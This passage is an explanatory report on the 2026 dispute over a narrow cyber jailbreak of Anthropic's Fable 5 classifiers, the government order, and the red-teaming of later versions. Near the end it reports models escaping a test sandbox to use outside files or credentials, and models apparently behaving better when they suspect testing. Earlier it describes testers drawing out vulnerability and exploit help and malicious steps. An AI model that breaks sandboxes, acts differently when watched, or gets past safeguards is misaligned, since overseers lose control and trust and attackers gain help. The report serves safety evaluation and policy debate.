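Amazon has not publicly confirmed the work, so outsiders know the report mainly through people who read it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls, got a copy from Anthropic. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used prompts to find vulnerabilities and produce test scripts, which someone could develop into code that demonstrates an attack. According to the newspaper's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), the researchers tried this only on publicly known flaws and on code in which they had planted flaws, and the report contained no new flaws in real software.

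Anthropic spent the following two weeks checking the evidence with the government and Amazon. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked as a precaution.

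This is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because known and planted flaws are often easy enough for weaker models to find. Mythos 5 worries people because it can find and exploit flaws that other models can't. Testing whether the technique unlocked that ability would require code with much harder flaws, and Anthropic's account doesn't describe such a test.

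The boundary is also difficult to enforce. According to a list Anthropic published in July, Fable 5's classifiers should stop the model from writing exploits and from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. Searches for easier flaws count as low-risk, though the classifiers still block many of them for safety. But a request to check a program for flaws may look the same whether the flaw is easy to find or extremely subtle, and the difference may become clear only once the model has found it. A gap that lets through easy searches could therefore let through some hard ones.

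### Three views of the order

Anthropic complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding. It argued that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so nearly all new releases would stop if the government recalled every model with one. The company had said at launch that jailbreaks would occur, and had planned to make them narrow or expensive and to catch the rest through monitoring. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

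The administration thought a model as capable as Mythos needed a different standard. An official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they fell below that level, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration first so that the government could harden its own security. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's overconfidence and said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access when officials raised it. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and had heard no objection.

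Outside specialists disagreed. Moussouris thought officials had misread the research. She said defenders have to use AI this way, and that preventing it would make the models worse at finding and fixing bugs. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, was more sympathetic to the government. Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos 5 was too risky to release without safeguards. The newsletter argued that if those safeguards were easy to break, Fable 5 could pose the kind of foreseeable danger that would prompt intervention in other industries.

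That argument is valid, but it assumes the safeguards are easy to break, and one narrow bypass doesn't show that. The June testing and FAR.AI's July leaderboard both suggested otherwise. The order was also poorly suited to the danger it was meant to address, because a jailbreak works for a US citizen as well as for a foreigner. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users.

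The officials still had a reasonable complaint. On Friday morning nobody outside Amazon and Anthropic could be sure how broadly the technique worked. Anthropic could have blocked code analysis more strictly for a few days while both sides tested the technique, though this would have annoyed programmers. It eventually did roughly that, after the model had been unavailable for almost three weeks.

### The return on 1 July

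The government restored access to Mythos 5 for selected US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached what CyberScoop described as an agreement on new guardrails. Fable 5 came back the next day with an additional classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and the few answers that got through weren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

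The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, so it is weak evidence about variations. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so its approval of the old safeguards is awkward for the government's case. But Anthropic is the source for that assessment, and readers couldn't look up the tests. The Center for AI Safety noted reports that officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

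Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its engineers on hand during testing. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to reserve computing power for government researchers. It opened a HackerOne channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Fortune (2026) interpreted the commitments as an attempt to address security concerns before they could delay another release.

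The company also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. Such a scale would have helped on 11 June, when Amazon, Anthropic and the White House had no common way to describe what the researchers had found.

### A missed flaw or a disagreement about severity

The red-teaming missed the specific gap that Amazon reported. The classifiers were supposed to block that behaviour, if only as a precaution, and the system card describes no test that found the gap. But the testers had already found related weaknesses. ALICE had reported uneven blocking of borderline work. UK AISI had drawn out answers about both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and its attack sometimes went on to carry out malicious steps, which sounds more serious than anything in the accounts of Amazon's report. Section 3.3 of the card described these weaknesses, so anyone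 who had read it on Tuesday had little reason to be surprised on Thursday.

The dispute was therefore mostly about severity. All sides accepted that Fable 5 had produced the outputs. They disagreed about whether the outputs mattered when other models could produce them too, and whether a narrow gap in a very capable model's defences was a sign of wider ones. More testing before launch might have revealed the gap without settling either question.

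Anthropic's later policy supports its view that the behaviour was minor. When it released Opus 5 in July, its classifiers began to allow searches for flaws in source code while still blocking searches in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspected that the company had improved its classifiers but couldn't extend the improvement to Fable because of its problems with the White House. Fable 5.1 got the same rule in September, so any customer could now ask it to find flaws in source code, which had been central to the June dispute. This doesn't prove that the officials were wrong, since Anthropic set the rule, but it suggests that the company didn't think the ability dangerous.

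Several parts of the programme worked. The tasks were easy enough that a failure was informative, and the comparison with older models showed a large improvement. UK AISI found the most important weakness quickly, and Anthropic published the finding on launch day, along with most of the caveats a critic would have raised. Outsiders can criticise the details of this testing only because Anthropic published them.

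The worst weakness of the testing was lack of time. UK AISI, the most productive tester reported in the card, was still improving its attack when the model went on sale. Waiting another week or two could have shown whether the attack would work through a complete task. Heavy use of a substitute model also left little skilled effort for the real one. Anthropic and the government had apparently not agreed beforehand on what kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing the model, so they had to argue about it in a single day, under threat of an order.

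### How the testing changed for Fable 5.1

The system card for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, shows that Anthropic dealt with some of these weaknesses. This time Trajectory Labs attacked the model itself, sending it more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours. 10a Labs, which had spent 20 hours on testing in June, ran over 6,700 automated and manual prompts against Fable 5.1. Neither got an exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak.

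Anthropic also began testing the disputed area directly, measuring how often the classifiers blocked searches for flaws in source code, which they were meant to allow, and in compiled programs, which they were meant to block. It drew the examples from real traffic and had a language model grade them. Another test measured how often the classifiers interrupted purely defensive programming. Fable 5.1 blocked far less of this work than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5.

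Anthropic also overhauled its automated attacker. It removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, ran every model eight times, improved its checks on whether the attacker had cheated, and added a monitor for attempts to escape the test environment. Because the tasks had changed, it retested the earlier models and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker, Shade, on tasks it had written independently. Shade got useful answers to two of 100 borderline questions and none of 100 harmful ones. It also got the model to identify known flaws in code and sometimes demonstrate them, which the new policy allowed.

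Who decides what counts as a break remained a problem. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that in all of them the model had only answered requests its policy permits. Seven ended without a working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one only with help from a less capable model, and Anthropic wrote that it would expect such models to do as well unaided. That may be right, but Anthropic offered only an expectation here, whereas in June it had run the comparison on other models before making the same argument.

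Anthropic's headline claim also changed, from no universal jailbreak in June to no evidence of a critical one in September. The new claim is easier to meet, because a universal jailbreak that only a few specialists could find might not count as critical on Anthropic's severity scale. The card says that Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak, but the summary omits this.

UK AISI, the tester that had found the most in June, did not take part in this round. Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that the institute had tested Mythos 5 even though only selected US organisations could use that model, which makes its exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 hard to explain. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of testing don't fully replace the institute's work, because a contractor is less independent than a government institute.

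### Fable 5.2

UK AISI had resumed testing by the time Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design all tested the underlying model before release, though this doesn't mean they tested Fable's safeguards.

Those safeguards had become much less intrusive. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were just as robust. Both can be true if the classifiers have got better at telling attackers from programmers. But the robustness claim needs more evidence, because blocks are easy to count, while testing robustness requires skilled people to try to break the system. Professionals also had less reason to try to get around the safeguards by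 then. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine could apply for the less restricted Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes.

thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic didn't explain what results would have made it move the model into its higher category of cyber risk. The same gap had caused trouble in June, when nobody had settled in advance which jailbreak would be bad enough to act on.

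Anthropic also tested whether the new model breaks rules when a task tempts it to. It built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), most of them impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, Help Net Security reports that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the good behaviour may therefore be a response to the test, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use.
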